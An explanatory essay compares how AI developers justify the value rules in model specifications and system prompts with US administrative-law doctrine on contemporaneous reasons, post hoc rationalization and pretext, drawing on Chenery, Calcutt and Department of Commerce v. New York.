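# Contemporaneous reasons, post hoc rationalization and pretext in justifying AI value rules

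## Rules for AI behavior and the reasons given for them

Companies that develop AI models decide how those models should behave, including which requests they refuse, whether they take sides in politics, and what they tell users who ask for medical advice. A value rule is a decision about what a model should value, say, refuse or prioritize. Developers often give the public reasons for their value rules, sometimes together with the rule and sometimes months later, after users or journalists have objected to something the model did. When the reasons come later, it is hard to know whether the company is reporting why it made the rule or coming up with a defense of it.

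American courts have long dealt with the same problem in government agencies. Under the Chenery rule, named after a 1940s Supreme Court case, a court may uphold an agency's discretionary action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Courts also reject a stated reason that was not the real one. No court applies the Chenery rule to private AI developers, so anyone who holds a developer to it is arguing by analogy.

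### Where value rules live

Value rules appear most visibly in model specifications, published documents in which developers set out how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the one it published in January 2026 a constitution. A specification changes a model only when the developer trains the model on it. Anthropic has Claude write practice conversations to which the constitution is relevant, draft answers that fit it, and rank possible answers. The company can then train later versions on this material. It includes reasons as well as rules in the constitution because it expects a model that has learned the reasons to deal better with situations that no rule covers. The reasons are therefore training material too, so a company that rewrote them after a scandal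 might also change what its next model learns.

In training, each answer gets a score, called a reward, and the kinds of answer that score high become more common. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which people or other AI models judge outputs against specifications that the developer has typically written, and the developer refines the model over many rounds. A value rule can enter at this stage without anyone writing it down. If graders keep marking down blunt answers, the model will become less blunt, whatever the specification says about bluntness. A pattern that training produces without anyone intending it is called an emergent behavior.

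Developers can change a model's behavior faster with a system prompt than by retraining it. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message. OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and no message in a conversation can override them. Next come system-level rules, which OpenAI sets in the Model Spec or in a system message, then instructions from businesses that build products on the models, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, a user's request for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know a system message exists.

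Usage policies apply to people rather than models. A developer uses them to tell customers what they may do with the product, and enforces them by monitoring use and acting against accounts. A user who runs into a refusal usually cannot tell which of these sources, if any, produced it.

That last possibility matters because a company's reason for a rule explains a model's conduct only if the conduct came from the rule, and models regularly depart from the written rules. OpenAI gives several causes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company usually writes the document up to three months ahead of what its models do, so training lags behind the text. Training can also accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the text, and it can never cover every situation. A model may learn an unintended pattern that produces the right answers in training but fails when circumstances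 change. *SpecEval* (2025) tried to measure the gap using 2,360 prompts based on specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with AI models judging the answers of 16 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average. It did worse on some important points, including avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions.

### How courts review an agency's reasons

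Federal agencies write regulations, grant licenses and impose penalties using power that Congress has delegated to them by statute. In the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, Congress gave people a general right to challenge such actions in court. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, sets out the conditions. The person who sues must have suffered a concrete injury that is traceable to the agency's action and that a favorable ruling would probably repair. Disapproving of a policy is not enough. The action must also be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. A successful challenger under the Act gets a ruling against the action but no money.

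Judges must set aside an agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", a test that is mostly about the agency's reasoning. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court told judges not to substitute their own judgment for the agency's. Judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. An agency fails if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that conflicts with its own evidence. It also fails if it states only a conclusion, or if its explanation is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. An agency that reverses a policy must give a reasoned explanation, but it need not prove the new policy better than the old one.

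Judges normally review an agency's reasons using the administrative record, the materials that were before the agency when it decided. For many regulations, the agency has to give its reasons as part of the rulemaking procedure. It publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to the significant ones, and issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. If a government lawyer later defends the rule with a new argument, the judge can compare it with the reasons the agency published at the time.

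If the reasons fall short, the court can remand the decision, sending it back to the agency to explain or to make again. It can also vacate the decision, which nullifies it so that the agency can no longer enforce it against anyone. The Congressional Research Service, in *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), contrasts a regulation on student loan repayment, which can affect millions of borrowers, with a water permit that may concern one applicant. Vacatur would nullify either one. In limited circumstances, lower courts remand without vacating, and the rule stays in force while the agency corrects its explanation.

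The permissible scope of vacatur is disputed. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that block a government policy for everyone, and the ruling cast doubt on vacatur, which can have the same effect. In October 2026, the federal government asked the Court to decide whether the Act allows universal vacatur of agency rules, according to Supreme Court Report's docket page for *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026). The petition concerns who benefits when an agency loses and does not challenge the agency's duty to give reasons.

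### When a reason appeared, and whether it was real

Arguments about a company's or an agency's explanation for a decision often conflate timing with sincerity. Timing concerns whether the decision-maker gave the reason when it made the decision or only afterwards, and sincerity concerns whether it acted on that reason. For example, a developer that forbids its model to recommend doses of medication may have given its reason when it made the rule or only later, and in either case that reason may or may not be why it made the rule.

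| | The stated reason was real | The stated reason was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Given at the time | The launch memo cites the danger of injury from wrong doses, and that danger drove the decision. | The launch memo cites the danger of injury, but the company made the rule to please a partner that sells a medical app. |
| First given later | The company records nothing, and a year later it truthfully tells reporters that it feared injuries. | The company records nothing, and a year later it tells reporters that it feared injuries, though it acted to please the partner. |

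A contemporaneous reason is one that the decision-maker relied on and recorded when it made the decision, such as the reason in the honest launch memo. A post hoc rationalization is a reason first offered after a decision in order to defend it. Whatever the company first tells reporters a year later is a post hoc rationalization, even if it is true. A pretext is a stated reason that was not the real one. If the company in fact acted for its partner, the fear of injuries is a pretext, whether the company wrote it down on the first day or a year later.

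A late explanation is only weak evidence of dishonesty, because people often make sensible decisions without writing down why, and a careful liar can record a false reason on time. Timing and sincerity also require different proof. A dated document can establish when a reason appeared, but not that anyone acted on it. For that, an investigator needs private messages, testimony, or a mismatch between the reason and what the company later did. The Chenery rule deals only with timing. It excludes a sincere explanation that comes a year late but not a false one in the launch memo, so courts need separate law for pretext.

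A reason given sincerely at the time of a decision can still be foolish, and the best available reason may be one given only afterward. Many decisions also have several reasons, so a stated reason can be real and still explain only a small part of the decision.

### A hypothetical rule about political parties

Suppose a company's AI model will describe political parties' platforms and records and set out the arguments on each side, but declines to say which party is better. In its published specification, the company explains that people of every political view should be able to trust the model. Shortly before an election, critics accuse the company of shielding the governing party from an unflattering comparison. The company responds that its models make too many factual errors when they compare parties, a reason it has never published.

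The new reason might be the true one. Perhaps engineers tested the model before launch, saw the errors and ruled out verdicts because of them, while a colleague in communications wrote the sentence about trust because it read better. The first reason would then be a pretext, even though the company gave it at the time, and the later reason would be sincere. Or perhaps trust was the real reason, and nobody thought about errors until the critics appeared. Or perhaps the company wanted to avoid a quarrel with the government, and both reasons it gave are false. The public statements are equally consistent with all three explanations.

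OpenAI's default rule is that its assistant should describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and take no stance on most moral questions. Users can override the default by asking for one side's case. But in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI counts refusing to engage with a political question, without a valid justification under the Model Spec, as one of five forms of bias. It tests for these forms with about 500 questions on 100 topics.

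OpenAI has also published more than one reason for staying neutral. In the article on political bias, OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to learn, which works only if they trust it to be objective. In the Model Spec, the company says that forming opinions is a core part of autonomy and that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". These reasons are compatible, and both texts date from October 2025, so the difference does not suggest pretext. But OpenAI also lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among the Model Spec's general goals. That goal could motivate almost any rule about politics, and readers cannot tell how much it influenced this one.

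An agency that adopted the hypothetical rule would have to support its claim about trust with evidence, such as surveys in which users lost confidence in a model that picked a side. If the agency had collected no such evidence before it decided, a court could send the rule back even if every official involved sincerely believed in the rule.

### Public agencies and private developers

The main obstacle to applying any of this to AI companies is that they are private. The Administrative Procedure Act defines an agency as an "authority of the Government of the United States". As the Congressional Research Service notes, an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. The agency's reasons help a court check that it used that power for the purposes Congress had in mind. Nobody delegated public power to an AI developer. It doesn't need a statute to decide that its model won't compare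 parties, just as a publisher doesn't need one to turn down a manuscript, and no general law requires the developer to explain its decision.

AI developers' rules also lack the legal procedures that let courts review agency decisions. A user who dislikes a refusal would struggle to show the kind of injury that lets someone sue an agency. It is unclear what would count as a final decision, since OpenAI describes the Model Spec as continuously updated. No statute requires the company to compile a record for a judge. Some courts have declined to review even agencies' own press releases and other publications because these are not "agency action", and much of what developers publish about their rules looks more like a press release than a regulation.

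Still, the analogy has some appeal. Kolt and colleagues observe that the choices behind constitutions and model specifications are often opaque and lack sufficient public input or scrutiny. They contrast the private corporations that make those choices with the accountable processes that ideally produce law. They want designers to build legal rules and methods into AI systems, which is different from a duty to give reasons, but such a duty addresses this sort of opacity in government.

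OpenAI has also committed to being transparent about "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior" in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, and to disclosing more when it significantly adapts that behavior, for example through system messages. In *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), it told users that if a response feels off, the Model Spec helps clarify whether the behavior is intentional "and why". Critics can hold the company to these statements without treating it as a government department.

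A voluntary promise is a weaker basis than a statute because OpenAI decides which rules are important and can amend the promise. In these passages, OpenAI also does not commit to publishing the reasons it relied on at the time, as opposed to the best reasons it can give now. Even the company could find it difficult to identify the original reasons, since two contributors could support the same sentence for different reasons. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, and staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications weigh in before a broad group approves each update.

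## SEC v. Chenery and the rule that only contemporaneous reasons count

The Chenery rule comes from a dispute over shares in a utility company. The Supreme Court ruled against the SEC in 1943 but for it in 1947, so the people whose profits were at stake lost them despite winning the first case.

### The managers' shares

In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company, meaning that its assets were shares in other companies. It controlled water, gas and electric utilities in thirteen states and one foreign country. Under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, it could reorganize only with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The SEC had to decide whether a plan was "fair and equitable" and whether it would harm investors, consumers or the public.

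Federal's managers controlled the company through a special class of shares, Class B. Their first three plans gave Class B holders a stake in the new company, and the managers withdrew them after the Commission objected. The fourth plan, filed in March 1940, canceled the Class B shares and gave nearly all of the new company to the holders of preferred stock. While the Commission was considering these plans, the managers, among them C. T. Chenery, bought 12,407 preferred shares through brokers, just under 8% of the total. They admitted that they bought the shares to protect their interests in the company. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under the plan.

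The Commission found no fraud, and conceded that "honesty, full disclosure, and purchase at a fair price" marked the transactions. It still ruled against the managers because they were fiduciaries, people who must put others' interests ahead of their own, and in its view fiduciaries could not trade in the company's stock while their own plan was pending. In September 1941 it approved an amended plan that made the managers surrender their shares at cost plus 4% interest, while the other 6,000 preferred stockholders received stock in the new company. The Commission relied on equity, the judge-made law that governs trustees, and said it was merely applying principles that courts had already laid down.

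### The 1943 decision

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Commission had misread those principles. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for four of the seven justices who took part, pointed out that courts did not forbid managers to buy their company's shares merely because they were managers. The cases the Commission had cited involved people such as trustees who dealt in property they held for others and a controlling stockholder who schemed to defraud creditors.

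The Commission's lawyers offered the Court a better argument. They said that managers largely control the timing and course of a company's reorganization, and that the Commission had studied enough reorganizations to know how dangerous it was to let managers trade during one. Frankfurter agreed that Congress had given the Commission power to go further than the courts and act on such grounds. But the Commission had not used that power, and had said it did not intend to go beyond existing judicial doctrine. The Court therefore judged the order only on the grounds the Commission had originally given for it.

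Appeals courts normally affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter treated the Commission's order differently, comparing it to a case that depends on a fact only a jury can find. Appeals judges cannot supply the jury's missing finding, and he thought they also could not supply a missing policy judgment that Congress had assigned to an agency.

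Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, thought the Commission's grounds were already clear: the managers had privileged information about the plan and stood to profit from it. He wrote that the Court could make the Commission use more words, but more words would hardly clarify its purpose. He also feared that judges who demanded elaborate findings would end up deciding policy instead of law, which Frankfurter wanted to prevent.

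### The same result on new reasons

After the remand, the reorganized company asked the Commission to treat the managers' shares like everyone else's. Nobody introduced new evidence, according to the court of appeals' 1946 decision in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. In February 1945 the Commission refused the request, this time on the basis of the 1935 Act and its own experience. It explained that managers in a reorganization draft the plan, can amend it whenever they like, and may learn early what the Commission thinks of it. They also set dividend and accounting policies that affect the share price. Managers buying shares are tempted to use these powers to keep the price low. They might do so without evil intent, and nobody could realistically prove afterward that they had not used the powers this way.

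The court of appeals reversed again because it thought the 1943 decision ruled out such an order. In June 1947 the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier, wrote that the first decision had rejected the Commission's reason but left the result open. He added that an agency must state its basis clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at it. The Commission was applying a new standard to purchases the managers had made years before, but any case that raises a new question has some retroactive effect. The Court had only to weigh that effect against the harm of letting the managers profit.

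Justice Robert Jackson, who had been in the majority in 1943, wrote an exasperated dissent, which Frankfurter joined. The order, the evidence and the legislation were all unchanged, he wrote, and the Court was deferring to the Commission's experience with a problem the Commission had never faced before. He thought this made judicial review "a hopeless formality".

Only four justices signed the 1947 opinion, and Lawson and Postell (2023) call its foundations relatively flimsy. They object to the Commission's freedom to make new policy in a single case instead of by general rule, not to the requirement that an agency defend its decision on the grounds it originally gave.

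### What the remand achieved

The managers' victory in 1943 only gave them another chance to argue their case. The reasons the Commission gave in 1945 look a lot like the argument its lawyers had made to the Court two years before. So the Chenery rule allowed the Commission to rely on a late reason once the commissioners had adopted it themselves, in an order that managers in later cases could cite back to them.

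That seems to have made some difference to the content. The commissioners noted that repayment at cost would be the wrong remedy if managers had paid more than their shares turned out to be worth, and that incidental purchases might deserve no special treatment. A lawyer defending a single order has no need to draw such distinctions. But the improvement was modest. In an internal memo, Frankfurter (1946) complained that the Commission had discussed conflicts of interest in general and then decided the case without connecting the two, although one linking phrase would have been enough. Jackson objected that the Commission still had not committed to any rule, so managers could not know in advance which purchases it would punish.

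The commissioners were free to decide differently on remand, so the remand had a point even though they reached the same result. Finding out how often reconsideration changes the outcome requires many cases. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, studied decades of appeals by military veterans who had been denied benefits. The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sends almost 80% of its cases back to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and four-fifths of those remands are for inadequate explanation. These remands have greatly lengthened the process, but the Board grants claims at the same rate as before. In one case, the court ordered a fuller explanation on a point that the veteran's lawyer had expressly waived. The veteran had been waiting ten years and wanted a decision on the existing evidence.

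These figures are damaging, but they do not apply easily to a case like Chenery. A separate statute requires the Board to give reasons, and the judges differ so much in what they accept that the Board may not be able to learn from them. Most of the disputes also concern one person's medical or service history rather than policy. Ridgway and Ames themselves argue that the Chenery rule should apply to policy judgments and the general facts behind them, and that courts should simply correct clear errors about the facts of an individual case.

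### Why courts insist on the original reasons

The law professor Kevin Stack defends the rule on constitutional grounds. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency without giving it a principle to follow. A phrase like "fair and equitable" constrains very little unless the agency explains how its decision follows from that phrase. Stack therefore treats a contemporaneous explanation as a condition of the delegation, one that the agency's lawyers cannot satisfy later. This would explain why courts treat agencies more strictly than Congress, whose statutes they often uphold for reasons that no legislator gave.

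The argument is hard to reconcile with *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), in which the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot cure an unconstitutional delegation by adopting its own limits. If an agency's self-restraint cannot save a statute, it is unclear why the agency's explanations should affect the statute's validity. Reasons could still help courts check whether an agency stayed within a valid delegation, but a useful check need not be a constitutional requirement. In *Chenery Unmasked* (2012), the law professor Richard Murphy regards the rule as judge-made law that courts may change.

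Frankfurter himself justified the rule by arguing that courts should not take over the agency's judgment. *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (Federalist Society, 1999) summarizes a debate in which administrative law scholar Ronald Levin and Judge Laurence Silberman defended this view. Silberman described how easily a judge can take over that judgment. The judge asks the agency's lawyer, in a friendly way, whether the agency means to argue a certain point. The lawyer wants to win and says yes, so the judge's idea becomes the agency's position.

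This is a good reason to stop judges from inventing policy, but it fits the facts of Chenery less well, because there the Commission's own lawyers made the better argument. Much depends on whether such lawyers speak for the officials who decided. The commissioners might have discussed the argument at length, or never have seen it until it appeared in a brief. Levin was willing to let a lawyer show that a reason had been part of the agency's thinking all along, even if the agency had expressed it badly. A court would then look for evidence that the agency held the reason when it decided, rather than check when the reason was first stated.

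Levin and Silberman also thought that the rule disciplines agencies. Once an agency has a policy in place, Levin said, it has an incentive to offer any rationale that will preserve it. If only its original reasons count, it has to examine the policy before anyone sues. That is plausible, but the panel had little evidence for it and called for more data. The veterans' cases are discouraging, since years of remands did not change how often the Board granted claims. Disciplining agencies also burdens them. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* traces most of the burdens that courts have placed on rulemaking to review for arbitrariness, which requires an agency to have a strong justification ready when it adopts a rule. Some of the rules this impeded would have protected workers or the environment. An agency may respond to strict review by reasoning more carefully or by making fewer rules.

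The remaining justification is notice. Levin said that contemporaneous reasons let the public know who made a rule and why, and so protect people's ability to influence it. This is convincing for a regulation that an agency publishes in draft, but it was not much use to Federal's managers, who bought their shares between 1937 and 1940 and only learned in 1945 the reason that defeated them. The Chenery rule requires an agency to give its reason when it decides, and by then the people affected may already have acted.

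Christopher Wright, the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, told the same panel that the rule can be unfair to agencies. A company often hires new lawyers for its appeal, who state its complaint more clearly than the old ones did. The agency's response then looks like a post hoc rationalization, even though nobody had properly raised the point with the agency before.

### Critics of the rule

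Judge Henry Friendly hoped to find a principle that would settle every *Chenery* case. "The grail has eluded me," he wrote in a passage that Murphy quotes, and he came to doubt that such a principle existed. Friendly (1969) concluded in *Chenery Revisited* that courts were applying three separate principles under one name.

The rule clearly bars a lawyer from supplying a policy judgment that nobody at the agency made, and that was enough to decide the case in 1943. It is less clear about amplification, a later and fuller statement of reasons that the agency already gave. If an agency says that a pesticide is "unsafe for children", its lawyer can presumably explain in court how children come into contact with it. If the lawyer adds that the pesticide also kills bees, that is a new reason. A judge could classify many explanations between these two as amplification or as a new reason, and here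 Friendly's pessimism seems justified.

Judge Patricia Wald, who reviewed many agency decisions on the federal appeals court in Washington, criticized the rule on more practical grounds. She wrote that if she were to relax any part of the law on agency reasoning, it would be the ban on new explanations by government lawyers. Even when such an explanation would win the case and everyone knows the agency would gladly accept it, the court has to send the case back, and the agency copies its lawyer's brief into a new decision.

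Levin's point about incentives is a partial answer. An agency in litigation will gladly accept almost any argument that wins, so its support for one is weak evidence of what it would have concluded with an open mind. Silberman added that remands impose little burden and make agencies take political responsibility for their choices, but the veterans' cases suggest that the burden can be very large. Neither answer helps much when officials had considered the winning point but left it out of their decision.

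Richard Murphy goes further and argues that the Court was wrong to state the rule categorically. He says that relying on a late reason is sometimes sensible, and that judges who see this respond by "cheating", finding ways around the rule with or without admitting it. This practice, which he also describes in *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*, makes the law look clearer than it is. Murphy would replace the ban with a rule of reason, under which courts would ask whether accepting a particular late explanation makes sense.

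Open exceptions would give the friendly judge in Silberman's example little new freedom, because a judge can already quietly reclassify a new reason as an old one without having to justify it. Murphy seems right that open exceptions would be better than hidden ones. But agencies might prepare their decisions less carefully if they knew that a good enough reason offered later could save them.

### Calcutt and harmless error

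The Supreme Court enforced the rule strictly in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had barred Harry Calcutt, the former head of a Michigan bank, from the industry and fined him $125,000 over his handling of a group of troubled loans. A court of appeals found that the agency had misunderstood what the law required it to prove about the harm he caused, but upheld the sanctions because it thought the evidence was sufficient under the correct test. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing oral argument. Because the agency had discretion over whether and how severely to punish Calcutt, it had to reconsider the matter itself. A court need not send a case back to the agency if there is no real doubt about the outcome, for instance because the law requires that outcome.

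In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court warned against reading *Calcutt* too broadly. The case concerned companies that wanted to sell flavored e-cigarette liquids. The Food and Drug Administration had told applicants that their plans to keep the products away from young people would be important, then rejected these companies' applications without considering the plans. It argued in the Supreme Court that the omission was harmless. The court of appeals had refused to consider this kind of argument unless the law left the agency no other choice. The justices thought this exception was too narrow, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to consider whether an error was prejudicial. They sent the question back to the court of appeals.

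Harmless error and the Chenery rule can be reconciled in principle. A court that finds an error harmless concludes that it made no difference to the agency's decision, whereas a court that accepts a post hoc rationalization upholds the decision on a ground the agency did not use. In practice, a judge who is sure that the agency would have done the same thing without the error may be tempted to present a post hoc rationalization as a finding of harmless error. *Wages and White Lion* leaves lower courts to work out how sure they must be before finding an error harmless.

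Agencies' duty to give good reasons is less secure. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, notes that the Supreme Court still applies the duty but warns that its conservative majority could cut it back. The text of the Administrative Procedure Act contains little about explanations. When Congress passed the Act in 1946, the Court's most recent decision defining arbitrary action was from 1935, and it had upheld a regulation solely because a lawyer suggested a plausible justification for it. Pierce hopes the Court will leave the duty alone, because without it each new president could reverse the last one's policies with little justification. The Chenery rule is older than the Act and does not depend on its wording, but it would matter less if agencies had to give fewer reasons.

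### Applying the justifications to an AI developer

In the hypothetical about political parties, the company's specification gave users' trust as the reason for the model's refusal to pick a party, and the company brought up factual errors only after critics attacked the rule. If an agency had done this, a court would disregard the argument about errors and judge the rule only on the argument about trust.

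Two of the justifications are much weaker for a private company. Stack's argument does not apply, because Congress delegated nothing to the company. There is also little danger of anyone taking over the company's judgment, since a journalist who finds the argument about errors convincing has not taken anyone's power. A press officer could in effect replace the judgment of the people who made the rule by inventing a reason they never considered, but the company can deal with that by saying who made the rule and whose reason it is giving.

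The rule's disciplining effect carries over best. If the company expected critics to hold it to its published reason, it would have a motive to find out before launch whether verdicts on parties really reduce users' trust. An engineer who had seen the factual errors would have a motive to get them cited as a reason in the specification. The pressure would be weaker than on an agency, though, since no court can send the rule back. The company could also protect itself by publishing a long list of respectable reasons for every rule. Justice Murphy's corollary, that a reason must be clear enough to test, would naturally address this, but someone outside the company would have to insist on it.

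The concern for notice also applies to AI rules, because the reason for a rule helps people predict how far it extends. If the company is worried about trust, its model should refuse to pick a party even when the model has all the facts right. If the company is worried about errors, the refusal should end once the model becomes accurate, and until then the model should perhaps also stop comparing the parties' budgets. A business building a voter guide on the model would want to know which concern is behind the rule.

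The strict Chenery rule is harder to defend outside a courtroom. A judge has to uphold a decision or send it back, so excluding late reasons altogether is workable. The company's users and critics don't face that choice, so they can give the argument about errors some credence, though less because it came late, and ask to see any tests the company ran before launch. Murphy's rule of reason suits them better than a ban on late reasons. If the company wants the argument to count in full, it can do what the Commission did in 1945 and make the decision again on that ground. Its critics could still ask why the model refused to compare the parties before then.

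## Department of Commerce v. New York and the stated reason that was not the real one

The Chenery rule did not help opponents of the citizenship question on the 2020 census, because Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, gave his reason for the question in the March 2018 memo that announced it. He wrote that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this explanation was reasonable. It still sent the decision back, because the evidence indicated that Ross had acted for some other reason.

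### The search for an agency to ask

The census determines how many House seats each state gets and affects how the government distributes federal money. For most of the period from 1820 to 1950, census takers asked every household about citizenship. After that, the government asked only a sample. The Census Bureau, the statistical agency inside the Commerce Department, opposed bringing the question back for every household because it expected fewer noncitizens to respond, which would make the count less accurate.

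Ross took office in early 2017 and began working toward a citizenship question about a week later. Nothing in the documents from that time suggests he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy, Earl Comstock, did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". Comstock looked for another agency to request the data, and tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked his staff whether Ross could add the question without a request from anyone.

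Commerce staff also suggested that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division might want the data for voting rights cases. The Division showed no interest until Ross himself contacted Attorney General Jeff Sessions. On December 12, 2017, the Justice Department sent a letter formally requesting the data, explaining that judges in these cases need to know how many citizens of voting age live in an area, and that the existing survey had large margins of error and did not cover individual census blocks. Commerce staff and advisers had contributed heavily to the letter. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of meeting the need, the Justice Department declined.

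In his March 2018 memo, Ross presented the decision as a response to this request. He compared four ways of getting the data. The Bureau recommended using records that other agencies already held, but those records were missing for more than 10% of the population. Ross chose to use the records and ask the question as well.

### How the challengers got the evidence

Eighteen states, along with cities, counties and immigrants' groups, sued in the federal district court in New York. In June 2018 the government filed the administrative record, which included the Justice Department's letter and the Bureau's analyses. Soon afterward, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a short memo of "background and context", disclosing that he had started considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it.

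The challengers replied that the record had to be incomplete. They asked Judge Jesse Furman to make the government complete it and to allow discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. Furman granted both requests at the same hearing.

Completing the record only gives challengers what the agency should have filed in the first place. The government did not dispute that it had left things out, and it agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Most of what the public knows about Comstock's search comes from these pages.

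Discovery goes further because it produces evidence from outside the record, such as officials' testimony about what they were thinking. Judges normally avoid this out of respect for another branch of government, but a 1971 precedent, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, permits it after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Furman thought the challengers had made that showing and ordered testimony from several officials, including Ross and John Gore, the acting head of the Civil Rights Division, who had drafted the Justice Department's letter. The Supreme Court blocked Ross's testimony but allowed Gore's. Gore agreed under oath that his department did not need the question to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

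When the case came back to the Supreme Court, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Furman had ordered discovery too early. At that point Furman knew mainly that Ross had favored the question from the start, solicited the request and overruled his own experts. Roberts thought this justified only completing the record. But the 12,000 pages then showed that voting rights had played an insignificant part in the decision. Roberts thought this largely justified the discovery that had taken place, so he considered all the evidence.

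This reasoning is less circular than it looks, because the justification came from documents that the challengers had a right to see anyway, not from the testimony itself. Justice Clarence Thomas had the better objection that Roberts never identified which documents amounted to a strong showing of bad faith, and relied on all the discovery after calling it only "largely" justified. The error may have made little difference, since Furman had found that the 12,000 pages proved pretext on their own. Roberts did not adopt that finding, though, so later judges can't tell how much evidence they need before they let challengers question officials.

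Ross's experience might also discourage officials from correcting an incomplete account, because his own supplementary memo helped the challengers.

### What the Court held

After a trial, Furman ruled against the government in his *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019). He found that the evidence did not support Ross's decision and that Ross's stated reason was a pretext. The Supreme Court reversed the first finding and upheld the second. Roberts wrote both parts of the opinion. The four other conservative justices joined him on the first, and the four liberals joined him on the second.

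On the first point, Roberts thought Ross had made a defensible choice under uncertainty. Using records alone, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it also asked the question. The Bureau predicted that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%, but it based this on longer questionnaires that people might have ignored for other reasons. Roberts thought it was Ross's job to weigh these considerations. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the liberals, considered the decision arbitrary even if Ross was sincere. Breyer knew of no example in which a lack of more precise citizenship data had hurt enforcement of the Voting Rights Act.

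The holding on pretext is narrow. Roberts concluded that the Justice Department's request could not adequately explain Ross's decision, and that the only reason Ross gave "seems to have been contrived". The law requires agencies to explain their decisions so that courts and the public can examine the genuine reasons. A contrived reason defeats that purpose, so Roberts approved the remand. He declined to hold that the question was invalid, so Ross could try again with a better explanation.

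Roberts also did not decide what the real reason was. Furman had found only that Ross acted "for reasons unknown but unrelated" to the Voting Rights Act, and that the challengers had not proved an intent to discriminate. So challengers had to rule out the stated reason to establish pretext, but they did not have to prove the real one.

Roberts distinguished the case from the ordinary one, in which officials have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. Politics, public relations and interest groups routinely influence policy, and a court may not reject a stated reason merely because officials also had others. A new secretary may arrive with a policy in mind, seek other agencies' support and ask lawyers to find a legal basis. Roberts also said that no single step in Ross's process was improper.

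His distinction makes sense because a judge is reviewing the official's actual decision. Testing a stated reason tests part of that decision if the reason was one of several that moved the official. But if it moved nobody, the judge could find it rational and still not learn whether the official acted rationally. The distinction does not settle how much influence a stated reason must have had. This problem of mixed motives returned in 2026, when the precedent came up in Anthropic's case against the Department of War.

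### The dissents

Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate explanation. He accepted that pretext might matter if the stated reason played no part in a decision, but thought the evidence fell far short of showing that here. Comstock may have approached Homeland Security because citizenship data is also useful for immigration policy. Five other Justice Department lawyers, including the chief of the voting section, had reviewed Gore's letter. The department may have declined to meet the Bureau because the Bureau's staff wanted to talk it out of the request. Ross had also modified his original plan after hearing from the Bureau, which an official only pretending to consider its advice would have had little reason to do.

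Courts presume that officials act properly, so Thomas would have resolved any doubt in Ross's favor. He wrote that a suspicious judge could pin the facts to a corkboard and join them with string to make them look like a conspiracy.

Each of his explanations is plausible, and together they make a finding of outright fabrication less certain. They are weakest on the early months of 2017, when Ross was already pursuing the question and nobody had mentioned voting rights. Thomas suggested that Ross might have had immigration in mind at first. If so, immigration started the process, but Ross did not give it as a reason in his memo. The documents don't rule out that Ross came to believe in the voting rights reason after his staff found it, as people often do with convenient arguments. Roberts's word "seems" reflects some of that doubt.

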